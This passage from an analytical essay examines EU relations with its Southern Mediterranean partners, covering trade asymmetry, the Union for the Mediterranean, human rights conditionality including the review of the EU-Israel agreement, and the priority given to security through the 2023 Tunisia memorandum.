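Youngs argues in a 2019 essay for IEMed that the EU opened its market further than its partners did, while critics such as Louati describe almost the reverse. Youngs and these critics are largely measuring different things. The EU had the lower tariffs while the agreements were taking effect, charging less on southern factory goods than southern countries charged on European ones. But the EU had been open before 1995, so the agreements required far more change from the Southern partners. Tunisia phased out its industrial tariffs over twelve years, finishing in 2008, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Tunisia Country Commercial Guide*.

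Both sides protected their farmers, but by different means. The EU's duties on Tunisian farm goods averaged 11.8 per cent, against almost nothing on industrial goods, and Tunisia's own farm tariffs were higher still. Freie Universität Berlin reported that around 80 per cent of southern farm exports entered the EU duty-free or at reduced rates, while more than 40 per cent of EU farm exports received no preference from the Southern partners. These figures understate the EU's protection because they leave out subsidies, as well as the quotas, seasonal limits and health rules that restrict imports of crops Europe also grows. Louati notes that the EU's direct payments to its farmers are in some cases worth more than the protection Tunisian farmers get from tariffs. Trade talks deal mainly with tariffs, so an equal tariff cut would remove most of a Tunisian farmer's protection and leave a French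 farmer's payments in place.

The EU's market was thus the more open one throughout, but the Southern partners did most of the new opening, and the EU kept the exceptions that mattered most to them. They could still gain from trade on these terms. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, calculates that Tunisia's exports to the EU grew fourfold between 1995 and 2024, while EU exports to Tunisia grew 2.7-fold. Ecorys' *Publication of the Final Report on the evaluation of the impact*, on a study of all six agreements for the Commission, also reports benefits on both sides, along with a need to address non-tariff barriers. A party with more bargaining power would have got a better deal, but trade statistics cannot show how much better.

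### "Our size fits all"

According to IEMed, Arab governments complained that the Neighbourhood Policy's action plans, which were meant to suit each country, narrowed the agenda to the EU's main priorities. The procedure makes the complaint plausible. The Commission wrote a report on the country, drafted a plan from it, and sent the draft to the member states, who adopted it as the EU's common position before the joint EU-partner council endorsed it. The Commission alone later graded the partner's progress. Lannon calls this "uni-bilateralism", meaning a policy that looks like an agreement between two parties but relies on documents that one of them writes. Some partners did contribute more than others, however, and the plans were not legally binding.

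The political scientist Federica Bicchi made a broader argument in her 2006 article "Our size fits all". She proposed judging a power that spreads norms by whether it lets the people affected help shape them, and whether it thinks critically about their likely effects and changes course if necessary. She argued that in the Mediterranean the EU mostly acted on a belief that Europe's history was a lesson for everybody, and so tended to reproduce its own institutions abroad. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin used the similar phrase "one size fits all" for a different complaint, that the EU offered every partner the same vague closer relationship, which asked too much of Syria and gave too little to Morocco.

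The documents provide good evidence for Bicchi's view. Under the 1995 agreement, the EU and Tunisia were to judge unfair business practices by criteria taken from the EU's founding treaty. The EU modelled its country reports, action plans and progress reports on the procedure for preparing candidates for membership, although it was not offering these countries membership. Even a partnership between equals might have begun this way, since officials tend to reuse the forms they know. Unequal dependence helps explain why the borrowed forms were adopted with so little rewriting.

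Adopting EU rules can be worthwhile for southern countries. A Tunisian packer who meets the EU's food rules can sell in 27 countries, while a separate set of Mediterranean standards would have opened hardly any new markets. But the Tunisian packer has to pay to adapt, and the European exporter does not. Louati recommends adopting EU rules only for products with real export prospects, such as olive oil and some fish, and leaving the rest of Tunisian farming under national standards. This seems a sensible compromise, and a government with more bargaining power might have asked for roughly the same thing from the start.

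### Equal chairs

The Union for the Mediterranean, founded in 2008, was an attempt to address the imbalance by changing the institutions. It introduced formal parity, meaning equal seats, votes or chairs regardless of actual influence. Its northern and southern presidents would jointly chair all meetings, from summits down to those of senior officials. Governments would submit proposed agenda items to both presidents. The secretary general of the new Barcelona secretariat would come from the south, and the Arab League would take part at every level despite Israel's opposition.

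These changes mattered because the Southern partners had previously lacked a regular way to propose things. They had held a veto from the start, since the political and security part of the old Partnership worked by consensus. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin, writing months after the launch, hoped the changes would encourage Arab governments to agree common positions before meeting the Europeans. Nicolas Sarkozy's original plan also appealed to the south partly because it did not mention conditions on how governments behaved.

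Southern governments gained an equal say in the Union for the Mediterranean, but they had no part in the EU's internal debates of late 2007 and early 2008, in which European governments decided what it would be. The Commission did the detailed preparation. The first projects were chosen to avoid deadlock, so they included cleaning up the sea and building transport links but not farm trade. The new body also had little money. Any EU funds for its secretariat had to come from the existing budget, and each project had to look for its own backers. The EU's main aid still went through the Neighbourhood Policy, which the new body did not change. The EU kept control of that policy, which had no southern chair.

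Parity also caused problems. Lannon warned that requiring unanimity among 43 members would reduce decisions to the "lowest common denominator". The southern chair was supposed to pass to a new country every two years, by consensus, but the Berlin researchers could think of only five governments that everyone might accept: Egypt, Jordan, Turkey, Mauritania and possibly Morocco. Egypt held the chair first, and Jordan has held it since 2012. The second summit, due in Barcelona in 2010, never took place. The southern members' inability to agree on a chair limited the value of parity, and the EU's trade weight had little to do with that.

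### What the weaker side could still do

The Southern partners had little power, but they still refused a great deal. Algeria, which had gas to sell, would not accept the Neighbourhood Policy's methods. Tunisia had no gas to sell, but its trade unions, farmers and campaigners pressed their government until the talks on the deeper agreement stopped. Other governments signed texts on human rights and carried on as before. Some played the EU off against the United States, Russia, China or the Gulf states, and some could offer or withhold help with migration. Freie Universität Berlin's report generally describes the Partnership as biased towards Europe, but it also states that the EU could not impose strict conditions.

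Hirschman came to think his 1945 book had missed that a small country may care more about its independence than a large one cares about controlling it, and can give its whole attention to a relationship the large one rarely considers. For a ruler in Tunis or Damascus, political reform could mean losing office, or worse, while for most European ministers it was one issue among many.

A veto, however, only preserves the existing situation, so it is most useful to whoever is content with it. The EU was content with the rules on farm trade, so southern governments gained nothing by refusing to sign a farm deal. Southern rulers were content with their own domestic arrangements, which the EU was asking them to change. The Berlin researchers describe such deadlocks as Nash equilibria, a game theory term for situations in which no party can do better by changing its position alone. A Nash equilibrium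 can be stable and still be worse for everyone than another outcome. Both sides might have gained from opening their farm markets together, for example, but neither had a reason to open first and face opposition from its farmers.

Unequal dependence is a good explanation of who wrote the drafts, which goods stayed restricted and who paid to adapt, but a poor one of why the norms stalled. Poland sent about 70 per cent of its exports to the EU in the late 1990s, close to Tunisia's share today, and had even less say over the rules, because candidates must accept EU law more or less as it stands. Poland adopted the rules anyway, with membership as the reward. The Southern partners also carried out the industrial tariff cuts, although the EU had designed them and they hurt some Southern firms. The Charter for Peace and Stability failed largely because of a territorial conflict between Southern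 partners, which more balanced trade with Europe would not have settled.

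## Conditionality: when rewards and penalties change behaviour

Conditionality means that one side ties a benefit to how the other behaves, as when the EU offered Poland membership in return for adopting its rules. Positive conditionality adds a reward for good conduct. An example would be the EU offering Jordan extra aid for holding fairer elections. Negative conditionality takes away something the recipient already has, as the EU would do if it cut Jordan's existing aid because the police beat protesters.

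The EU has mostly used positive conditionality. *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz, 2007) describes how countries that failed the EU's tests went without aid, association or membership, but rarely suffered further punishment. The EU loses nothing by withholding a reward, whereas a penalty interrupts existing trade or projects, so some Europeans also lose by it and lobby against it.

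A country can receive EU money and reform its courts without conditionality having caused the reform. The money may have been ordinary aid, such as funding for a sewage plant, that the EU would have paid whatever the courts were like. A justice minister may have come home from a month in Madrid convinced that judges need secure jobs, which is persuasion. Or the government may have wanted the reform anyway, as Tunisia's did after the 2011 revolution. Conditionality has worked only if the government would have left the courts alone without the offer, which researchers can rarely observe directly. In *EU democracy promotion in the neighbourhood*, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig call conditions aimed at a country's rulers "leverage" and support for democratic forces lower down "linkage". Linkage may help, but it doesn't require anything from the rulers in return.

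### The clause, the aid rule and "more for more"

The EU's main legal tool is the essential-elements clause, usually Article 2 of an association agreement. Human Rights Watch (2025) quotes the version in the agreement with Israel, which makes "respect for human rights and democratic principles" an essential element, both at home and abroad. The wording comes from the law of treaties, which lets a party suspend or end a treaty if the other side seriously breaches an essential provision. According to a text published by the European Ombudsman, the clause allows the EU to suspend the agreement in full or in part. Without it, a government would not breach a trade agreement by jailing its critics, and the EU would have little legal ground for bringing back tariffs.

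Under Article 79 of the Israel agreement, the EU would probably open consultations first and adopt "appropriate measures" only if those failed, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The measures could stop cooperation on a single subject or suspend the whole treaty. *Human rights in EU trade agreements* (Zamfir, 2019), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the human rights clause also gives European officials a standing reason to raise human rights, and that the EU has clearly preferred doing so to imposing penalties. By July 2019 the EU had never used the clause to suspend trade preferences under any of its trade agreements.

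The 1996 regulation that set up MEDA, the Partnership's aid programme, made human rights and democratic principles an essential element of the aid, so the EU could suspend it without affecting any treaty. European governments first argued about how to vote on a suspension, then agreed in 1998 that a qualified majority would be enough. They never used this power against a Southern partner. Schmid (2003), in *Linking Economic, Institutional and Political Reform*, a study for the research network EuroMeSCo, found a solid legal basis for conditionality in the Partnership but concluded that in practice it existed largely "only as a discourse".

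After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the EU tried larger rewards under the slogan "more for more". Governments that moved towards what officials called "deep democracy", with fair elections, a free press and independent courts, would get more aid, better market access and easier travel. Governments that violated rights could expect less. The EU set aside €350 million for several countries over the first two years of SPRING, the main new fund. When the Egyptian army removed the elected president in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait pledged $12 billion to the new authorities within days, and did not ask for elections. Better market access depended on the trade talks that stalled, and easier travel depended on European interior ministers, who did not want to issue more visas.

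### When a government gives in

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier published the external incentives model in 2004 to explain why the eastern European candidates adopted EU rules. They assumed that a government compares what it would gain by complying with what compliance would cost it at home. It complies when

reward × credibility > domestic cost.

The reward is what the EU offers, measured by how much the government values it. Credibility is how likely the government thinks the EU is to do what it has said. The domestic cost is what the people in power would lose, such as money, votes or control of the police. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also thought conditions work better when they are clear and the reward comes soon.

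A conditional reward can change a government's behaviour only if the government believes that it will get the reward if it complies and will not get it otherwise. Aid that arrives in any case gives it no reason to change. The formula can account for this if credibility is defined as the chance of getting the reward after complying minus the chance of getting it after refusing. A government that puts these chances at 90 per cent and 10 per cent would multiply the reward by 0.8.

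The figures below are invented, on a scale that puts the value of EU membership at 100.

| Government and reform | Reward | Chance if it complies | Chance if it refuses | Expected gain | Domestic cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership candidate: independent courts | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 | 40 | Complies |
| Morocco: EU product standards | 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 | 4 | Complies |
| Morocco: moving power from king to parliament | 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 | 30 | Refuses |
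| Regime that fears free elections | 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 | 200 | Refuses |

The candidate has a wide margin and would stop reforming only if credibility fell below 0.4. Morocco's margin on product standards is thin. If its officials thought they had a 60 per cent chance of getting the reward without doing the work, the expected gain would drop to 3 and they would stop. Better credibility would not be enough for the transfer of power, since even a certain reward of 15 is less than the cost of 30, so the EU would have to offer a much larger reward. Nothing the EU has would persuade the last regime. Its leaders expect to lose power in a free election and perhaps go to prison, and even guaranteed membership, at 100, is worth half of what they stand to lose.

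The same calculation applies to penalties, except that the government stands to lose something it already has. Suppose that losing its EU trade preferences would cost Tunisia 60, because it sells nearly three quarters of its exports to the EU. If Tunisian ministers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the EU will withdraw them, the expected loss is 1.2. Unequal dependence therefore increases the potential loss without making the threat believable. The same reasoning applies to a government that has to accept conditions to buy advanced chips.

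The model's main weakness is that nobody can measure these quantities in advance, so an analyst who sees a government refuse can always conclude afterwards that the cost must have been high. The model also treats a government as one person, when the minister who would receive the aid and the general who would lose control of the police may want opposite things. It becomes more useful when researchers fix their measures before studying many countries.

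### What happened in 36 countries

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz studied 36 countries in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and the Mediterranean. They measured democracy with the annual political rights rating from Freedom House, an American organisation, converted to a scale from 0 (no democracy) to 6 (full democracy). For each year from 1988 to 2000, they compared the best offer the EU was making to each country with the country's rating four years later, to allow time for an election. This gave 388 observations.

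Schimmelfennig and Scholtz graded each offer by size (partnership, association or membership) and by credibility. They rated Eastern European association agreements as highly credible because these came with strict political conditions and raised hopes of membership. They classed the Euro-Mediterranean agreements as association with low credibility because these offered similar benefits but had looser conditions and raised no hope of membership. Their calculation also allowed for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU, a shared land border with it, the number of democratic neighbours, and whether a country was in what they called the Islamic Mediterranean.

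The table gives estimates of how many points higher a country scored on the democracy scale than one with no tangible offer from the EU.

| Best offer from the EU | All countries compared together | Each country compared with itself over time |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, high credibility | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Membership, low credibility | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Association, high credibility | +2.3 | +0.6 |
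| Association, low credibility (the Mediterranean agreements) | +1.7 | −0.6 (not statistically significant) |

The effect is larger in the first column, which Schimmelfennig and Scholtz use to show its size. But that column partly compares Estonia with Algeria, which differ in many ways that no list of controls will capture. The second column is probably the safer guide. There, a credible offer of membership is associated with a gain of just over one point, which is still a lot on a seven-point scale.

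Schimmelfennig and Scholtz estimated the effect of Mediterranean-type agreements on democracy in nine versions of their analysis, changing the method, the time lag or the measure of democracy. The estimate was positive in three versions and negative in six, while the estimate for a credible offer of membership was positive and significant in all nine. They would have put the new Neighbourhood Policy in the same category as the Mediterranean agreements, and they concluded that, if their analysis had any predictive value, the policy was "doomed to fail on average as a policy of democracy promotion". The share of a country's trade that went to the EU did not consistently predict democracy either, so dependence on the European market was evidently not enough to make rulers reform.

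The evidence on the Mediterranean is limited, despite the 388 observations. The EU signed the first of these agreements in 1995 and the record of offers ends in 2000, which leaves at most six years for any country. The EU may also have offered membership to countries that were already becoming democratic. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz tested for this and found that the effect of a membership offer remained when they left out the countries that were already free, and when they looked only at changes from year to year. They could not tell from their data how Morocco would respond to a credible offer of membership, because the EU never made one.

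The article from this work, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), again reported strong effects where the EU offered membership in return for political reform. Later work makes the success look less complete. Börzel and Schimmelfennig (2017) found that democracy and government effectiveness had improved overall in central Europe, south-eastern Europe and the former Soviet states over twenty years, but the regions had followed separate paths and the eastern countries had not caught up. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government weakened the courts and the independent press from 2010, six years after the country joined the EU. The model can explain this, because a government has little reason to keep complying once it has received a reward that the EU cannot easily take back.

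### Where the EU used penalties

The EU has imposed penalties under its human rights clauses, but mostly in Africa. The Cotonou Agreement governed its relations with African, Caribbean and Pacific states from 2000 to 2023. Under Article 96, a side that thought the other had violated human rights, democratic principles or the rule of law could call consultations and, if these failed, take measures. In the text published by the Council of the EU, these measures had to be proportional to the violation and disrupt the agreement as little as possible, with suspension as "a measure of last resort". In *The effectiveness of human rights clauses in EU trade agreements*, a report for the Green group in the European Parliament, Van Elsuwege and De Coninck found that the EU had taken such measures in only a limited number of cases, mainly under this agreement.

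Conditionality has had mixed results. Togo's government accepted 22 commitments in consultations in 2004, and the EU restored full cooperation after the country held a credible parliamentary election in 2007. In Burundi, the EU stopped direct support to the government in March 2016, after violence over the president's third term. Foreign donors paid for around half of the national budget at the time, but the government refused to give in, and the EU lifted the measures only in 2022, under a new president.

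The EU found it easier to be strict in Africa. Many of the cases followed a coup or a rigged election, so there was little argument about whether a breach had occurred. Holding an election is also a clearer condition than "make progress on the rule of law". The penalties applied to aid, which the EU could redirect to charities and UN agencies without upsetting European exporters. Unlike some Mediterranean governments, Burundi did not police a migration route or supply gas.

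Syria is the only Southern partner that the EU punished severely. The EU and Syria had negotiated an association agreement but never signed it. In May 2011, as the army fired on protesters, the EU shelved the draft, stopped its aid projects with the government and banned arms sales. In September it banned imports of Syrian oil, most of which had gone to Europe, and suspended parts of a 1977 cooperation agreement that predated the essential-elements clauses. European governments had agreed on harsh measures within months, without the clause that the EU had designed for such a case. Bashar al-Assad fought on until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The sanctions may have weakened his government, but they did not make it behave better. His enemies meant to remove him and quite possibly kill him, so no trade measure could have persuaded him to give way.

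### The review of the agreement with Israel

The EU did use the clause against Israel, and took the procedure further than it had with any other Southern partner. Spain and Ireland called for action in 2024 over the war in Gaza. On 20 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, 17 of the 27 foreign ministers backed a Dutch proposal to review whether Israel was complying with Article 2. The European Parliament's *Review of the EU-Israel Association Agreement* (2025) described the review as the first step in a procedure that could end in suspension. The review found "indications" that Israel would be in breach of its obligations, according to the EEAS's *Petition response* (2026).

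In July 2025 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, gave the ministers a list of ten possible responses. According to Agence Europe's *Revision of Association Agreement with Israel*, suspending the whole agreement or the political dialogue would need all 27 governments to agree. That September the Commission proposed a narrower step, suspending certain trade provisions, which would bring back tariffs on part of the trade. Agence Europe reported that the EU could do this on its own authority, without a dispute procedure, and that a qualified majority of governments could approve it. The Commission also paused its own bilateral support to Israel, except for civil society and the Holocaust memorial Yad Vashem.

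A qualified majority requires the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, or 15 of the 27, and they must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population (Murray, 2026, *EU ministers reject calls to suspend Israeli trade agreement over 'war crimes'*). The 17 governments that wanted a review would have been enough to meet the first requirement if all of them had also wanted a suspension. But Germany and Italy together have nearly a third of the EU's people, so they need only a few smaller allies to defeat a proposal on the population requirement.

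Spain, Ireland and Slovenia tried again in Luxembourg on 21 April 2026 to get the EU to suspend its trade agreement with Israel. A panel of UN experts had called for an immediate suspension the day before, but Germany and Italy blocked it, according to JURIST's *EU declines to suspend Israel trade agreement despite international pleas* (2026). Kallas said no government had changed its position on a full or partial suspension. The ministers did agree on a package of sanctions against extremist settlers and leading Hamas figures, which the EU adopted on 28 May.

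The argument then moved to goods from Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which the agreement does not cover. France and Sweden had suggested tariffs on them. Euronews' *EU struggling to find path to sanctioning Israeli settlements* (2026) reported that in July the EU's ambassadors could not find a majority for any option. In September Kallas was still pointing out, in an interview for The Irish Times' *Kaja Kallas* (2026), that a ban on this trade did not need unanimity. The Brussels Times' *EU faces pressure to suspend Israel trade deal after landmark petition* (2026) reported that on 12 November campaigners submitted a petition for full suspension of the agreement with 1,117,104 validated signatures. The Commission has until 12 May 2027 to reply. Eighteen months after the review began, Israel still had its trade preferences.

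The threat of suspension may have had a small effect while it was new. In July 2025, a few days before ministers discussed the ten options, Kallas announced that Israel had agreed to let more aid into Gaza, though EU officials were soon complaining about how little had changed. The Israeli government could see that suspension lacked enough European votes, and each failed attempt gave it less reason to worry. Other Southern governments could conclude that their own agreements were also unlikely to be suspended. Even if the EU had suspended Israel's agreement, it might not have changed Israel's behaviour, since suspension would have made some Israeli exports more expensive without stopping them, and Israel's leaders regarded the war as a matter of national survival.

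### Which explanation fits best

Belarus shows that strict enforcement of conditions is not enough on its own. The EU enforced its conditions there more strictly than elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, as Schimmelfennig and Scholtz note, but Alexander Lukashenko still rules the country as a dictator. The EU often applied its conditions inconsistently, and this is the most popular explanation for the weak results. *European Neighborhood Policy*, a paper that covers both the eastern neighbours and the Barcelona Process, uses Belarus to illustrate its argument that inconsistency was not the main problem. It attributes the failure mostly to weak incentives combined with high domestic costs. One country cannot prove that argument, particularly one that could lean on Russia.

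Turkey, a Southern partner that was also a candidate for membership, is the best evidence on how a reward's credibility affects reform. The EU recognised Turkey as a candidate in 1999, and over the next five years the Turkish parliament abolished the death penalty, reduced the army's political role and eased the ban on broadcasting in Kurdish. The EU opened membership talks in 2005 but froze part of them in 2006 over Cyprus, while the leaders of France and Germany made clear that they did not want Turkey to join. Reform slowed. The formal reward, EU membership, stayed the same throughout, but its credibility rose and then fell, and reform roughly followed. The Turkish government was also becoming more secure at home in those years and may have needed Europe less, so credibility was probably not the only cause.

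Schmid attributes the EU's reluctance to punish partly to the Partnership's design. The Commission expected freer markets to bring growth, and growth to bring political reform, so any penalty that hurt a southern economy would have undermined the expected path to reform. On that theory, it made sense, at least for a while, to keep paying a government that was liberalising its trade even if it was jailing its opponents.

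How much each factor mattered depended on the reform. A dependable reward was usually enough to change product standards or customs rules, but nothing the EU was likely to offer would have secured free elections. Reforms of intermediate difficulty, such as more independent courts or a freer press, might have gone further if the EU had paid promptly for progress and stopped paying when there was none. *The interest of values*, from the think tank ECFR, recommends much the same for the current EU candidates, with conditions applied "more consistently and predictably".

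### Conditions between partners

Some critics object to conditionality even where it works, because partners do not usually grade one another and the EU graded its Southern partners every year. Several legal scholars from the Global South argue that human rights conditions divide the world into a good North that judges and a bad South that must improve. The essential-elements clause is formally mutual, so Tunisia could in principle suspend its agreement over the way EU states treat migrants. But Tunisia would lose far more than the EU, so in practice only the EU can use the clause.

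Schmid replies that both sides had signed up to the same political goals in 1995, so conditions could simply turn a shared promise into a contract with clear terms. Schmid concedes that applying them heavy-handedly would contradict the idea of a partnership, but the partner countries themselves were beginning to ask for positive, gradual and negotiated conditions. This is a reasonable answer for economic reform, where the two sides often wanted the same thing. It is weaker on democracy, because the Barcelona Declaration also let each government choose its own political system, and several had signed it on that understanding.

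The eastern candidates accepted much more intrusive conditions than any Southern partner faced, and on the whole they did not regard them as illegitimate. They were going to join the EU and would then vote on its rules. The Southern partners had to meet conditions set by the EU, which would not admit them. This exclusion probably explains their resentment better than the conditions themselves do.

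Applying conditions selectively made the resentment worse. In April 2026 Kallas rejected the charge of double standards over Israel, saying that the EU was among the largest supporters of the Palestinians. That may be true, but it would hardly have satisfied a Burundian official who remembered losing European aid. Conditions that look unfair also work less well, because a ruler can more easily present compliance as surrender, which makes complying politically harder at home.

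Dropping the conditions would not have been neutral either. The partners were governments, and unconditional aid would have gone to ministries that ran prisons as well as schools. An opposition journalist in Ben Ali's Tunisia had little to gain from more respectful treatment of the government that censored him.

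## The priority given to security

Giving priority to security means choosing immediate control of a threat over agreed norms when the two conflict. Ben Ali's police hunted Islamist militants and his coastguard stopped boats bound for Italy, so a European minister who pressed him too hard about a censored journalist risked losing that help.

A government can have security interests without putting them first. France can want fewer bombings in Paris and fairer trials in Algiers, and it can usually pursue both. Its priority becomes clear only when it has to give one of them up, for instance when the foreign police force that knows most about a bomb plot got its information by torture. Cases where European governments had to choose are therefore much better evidence than speeches about the importance of security.

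Securitisation is a separate idea, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other political scientists developed in the 1990s. It means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. A minister securitises migration by calling it an invasion and asking parliament to suspend the usual asylum procedure. A government can put security first without securitising an issue, for example by quietly paying a foreign coastguard out of an ordinary budget for years. It can also securitise an issue without sacrificing a norm. According to *The EU's framing of the Mediterranean (1990-2002)*, European politicians argued after the attacks of September 2001 that more cultural exchange would help against terrorism. That argument helped create the Anna Lindh Foundation, which promotes dialogue between cultures.

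### Why the EU might not enforce its own conditions

The argument that security stalled the norms goes like this:

1. European governments want stability in the Mediterranean now, because their voters notice a bombing or a wave of boats within days.
2. The southern governments supply policing and border control that the EU cannot carry out on their territory.
3. Political reform might weaken those governments, or replace them with others that cooperate less.
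4. So the EU does not enforce the reforms it has asked for.
5. The southern governments notice, and stop expecting to lose anything by refusing.

The political scientist Annette Jünemann called the underlying problem the "democratization-stabilization dilemma". It affects the credibility of conditional aid more than the amount, since a government that expects the money either way gains nothing by reforming.

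A simpler, competing explanation is that the EU's rewards were too small. In that case, one would expect the EU to withhold the money and the government to refuse anyway, roughly as happened in Belarus. If the priority given to security was the problem, one would expect the EU to pay despite the refusal.

The claim that reform weakens a partner is doubtful, because a government that answers to voters may well last longer than one that relies on its police. But the turmoil of a transition comes first and the benefits may take a decade, by which time the European ministers who took the risk of supporting reform will have left office.

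### From the 1990s to the code of conduct

European leaders feared instability in North Africa before the Partnership existed. At Lisbon in June 1992, five months after the Algerian army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was winning, they listed possible threats to the region's stability. The list, which *The EU's framing of the Mediterranean (1990-2002)* quotes, included population growth, large-scale migration and "the growth of religious fundamentalism". In the negotiations over the Barcelona Declaration, the European side resisted including the free movement of people, partly because officials privately linked immigration with insecurity. One official told researchers years later that the Barcelona Process "was about the security of Europe, not an altruistic gesture".

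However, some of the Partnership's designers saw no dilemma because they expected reform and stability to arrive together. They had Spain in mind, which had become a democracy and joined the European Community within about a decade of Franco's death. The Common Strategy for the Mediterranean, which the EU wrote without its partners in 2000, referred to democracy and human rights more often than the texts the two sides had negotiated. There is thus good evidence that Europeans were afraid in the 1990s, but weaker evidence that they were already sacrificing norms. But the Common Strategy did move migration from social and human affairs to justice and home affairs, alongside smuggling and drug trafficking.

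The priority given to security became clearer after September 2001. According to Youngs's account for IEMed, European governments stepped up direct cooperation with Arab security services, while the EU started programmes against radicalisation and, at the request of Arab governments, avoided significant contact with Islamist parties. EU leaders said that the attacks had made reform more urgent, but did little about it. Algeria, which had been reluctant to free its trade, signed an association agreement in 2002 that included provisions on fighting terrorism. These changes cannot explain why the Charter for Peace and Stability failed, because the officials drafting it were stuck well before the attacks.

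The Partnership's own contribution was a code of conduct on terrorism, which 35 governments adopted at a summit in Barcelona on 27 and 28 November 2005, the tenth anniversary of the Declaration. The talks nearly collapsed. Arab delegates wanted the text to say that people under foreign occupation could legally use force, according to The Irish Times' *Summit adopts anti-terrorism code of conduct*. The leaders gave up on defining terrorism and left that to the United Nations, as Zawya (2005) reported, but condemned terrorism "without qualification".

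The European Union's *Euro-Mediterranean Code of Conduct on Countering Terrorism* (2005) is two pages long. In it, the governments agreed to exchange information "on a voluntary basis", to "strive" to ratify all 13 UN conventions against terrorism, to refuse asylum to terrorists and to consider inviting one another to emergency exercises. They promised several times to respect human rights while countering terrorism. Their one firm deadline was to conclude a UN convention with a legal definition of terrorism before the General Assembly's 60th session ended, but the session closed in September 2006 without one. The Partnership as a whole therefore produced little beyond a declared norm, even on the subject the governments cared about most.

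The same summit dropped a "common vision" statement in which the EU had wanted to link aid more directly to democratic and economic reform. The governments could still agree on a text about terrorism, but the statement failed because they disagreed about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, not because they had chosen security over reform.

Fernando Reinares, a Spanish terrorism scholar, defended the code in the Elcano Royal Institute's *The Mediterranean Region and International Terrorism*. He granted that failing to define terrorism was a mistake, because some Arab leaders sympathised with or even sponsored groups that the EU listed as terrorist. But every government at the summit regarded al-Qaeda and its affiliates as a threat, so their police forces could work together against them. Militants had recently attacked Casablanca, Istanbul, Sharm el-Sheikh and Amman as well as Madrid and London.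 Reinares also noted that most of the real cooperation took place between pairs of governments, outside the Partnership's institutions.

### The uprisings of 2011 and the turn to stabilisation

Ben Ali fell in January 2011, four weeks after the first protests. On 28 February Štefan Füle, the EU commissioner for the neighbourhood, told the European Parliament that Europe "was not vocal enough in defending human rights" and the region's democrats. *Europe 'should have backed democrats not dictators,' commissioner says* (Phillips) called this an unprecedented admission. After leaving office, Füle went further in Tunisian Monitor Online's *EXCLUSIVE INTERVIEW with Štefan Füle*, saying the EU had lived under "some kind of illusions" that deals with such regimes would guarantee stability for ever.

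"Stability" was a misleading word for what the EU had been supporting. A regime can last for decades and then collapse within a month, because the repression that keeps it in power also hides how many people want it gone. *Political Stability in Authoritarian Regimes* (Sottilotta, 2013) partly attributes the Western habit of choosing stability over democracy in the region to conceptual errors of this kind.

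Füle's admission led to the offer of "more for more", but the EU changed its priorities four years later. On 18 November 2015, five days after gunmen killed 130 people in Paris, the European Commission's *Review of the European Neighbourhood Policy* (2015) made stabilisation the policy's "main political priority". The EU's foreign ministers endorsed this in December in the *Council conclusions on the Review of the European Neighbourhood Policy* (2015). The Commission now thought that "more for more" had helped governments that already wanted reform but could not make other governments want it. It stopped publishing annual reports that graded every partner at once, and planned to assess each country against goals agreed with its government.

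The change was partly a response to failure. Several southern governments had complained that the old policy was too prescriptive, and many had asked for more help with security. The Commission also defined stabilisation broadly, to include jobs, corruption and a sense of injustice. But a government that did not want to discuss its courts could now choose other goals without receiving a bad grade. IEMed reported that European pressure on Arab governments to control migration dominated the first summit between the EU and the Arab League in 2019.

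### The Tunisia memorandum of July 2023

By the end of 2022 Tunisia had become the main point of departure for migrants crossing the central Mediterranean. President Saied had taken over most of the state's powers, and in March 2023 the European Parliament condemned what it called his racist discourse against sub-Saharan migrants and the attacks that followed. On 16 July the European Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with his government, with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the prime ministers of Italy and the Netherlands present.

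The European Commission's *EU comprehensive partnership package with Tunisia* (2023) included loans of up to €900 million, but only once Tunisia had a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose terms Saied had rejected that April. Tunisia would also get €150 million in budget support, which Carthage Magazine noted did not depend on the IMF. Another €105 million for migration, nearly three times the recent yearly average, would pay for coastguard boats, border management and returns. The EU set aside at least €6 million for legal routes to Europe.

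The memorandum did not make the money conditional on democracy (The Brussels Times, *EU and Tunisia reach political agreement on partnership without democracy conditions*). *The Memorandum of Understanding between the EU and Tunisia* (García Andrade and Frasca, 2024) compares it with the migration partnership that the EU and Tunisia agreed in 2014, when Tunisia was becoming a democracy. The 2014 partnership included migrants' rights, at least on paper, but the 2023 memorandum ignored asylum seekers, unaccompanied children and victims of trafficking, even though the EU was offering to help Tunisia deport people and Tunisia had no working asylum system.

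The Commission also signed the memorandum without the approval of the member states, which EU case law requires even for a non-binding text of this sort, according to García Andrade and Frasca. The member states' ambassadors had the matter on their agenda on 21 June but did not approve it. The foreign ministers later complained that the memorandum could not be "a valid template for future agreements". Skipping normal procedure is the sort of exceptional measure that scholars of securitisation look for, although the Commission has also overstepped its powers on more routine subjects.

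The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman's October 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission intends to guarantee respect* faulted the Commission for signing without a human rights impact assessment. The Commission had repeatedly insisted that it did not need one, but the Ombudsman's staff found that it had carried out a similar risk exercise before signing, covering human rights and the rule of law, and had not told the public. This was reassuring in one way, but it also meant that the Commission knew the risks when it signed a text with no monitoring system and no provision for suspending the money.

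The Commission replied that none of its migration funding went directly to the Tunisian authorities, because UN agencies, other international bodies and charities ran the projects under contracts with human rights clauses. The Ombudsman thought the reporting on those projects was sound, closed the case, and asked the Commission to publish its criteria for suspending a contract. In September 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, had found that the Commission had also failed to deal comprehensively with human rights risks in the EU's older trust fund for Africa, which had funded migration projects in Tunisia as well. The same month, The Guardian reported that officers of Tunisia's national guard had committed widespread sexual violence against migrant women.

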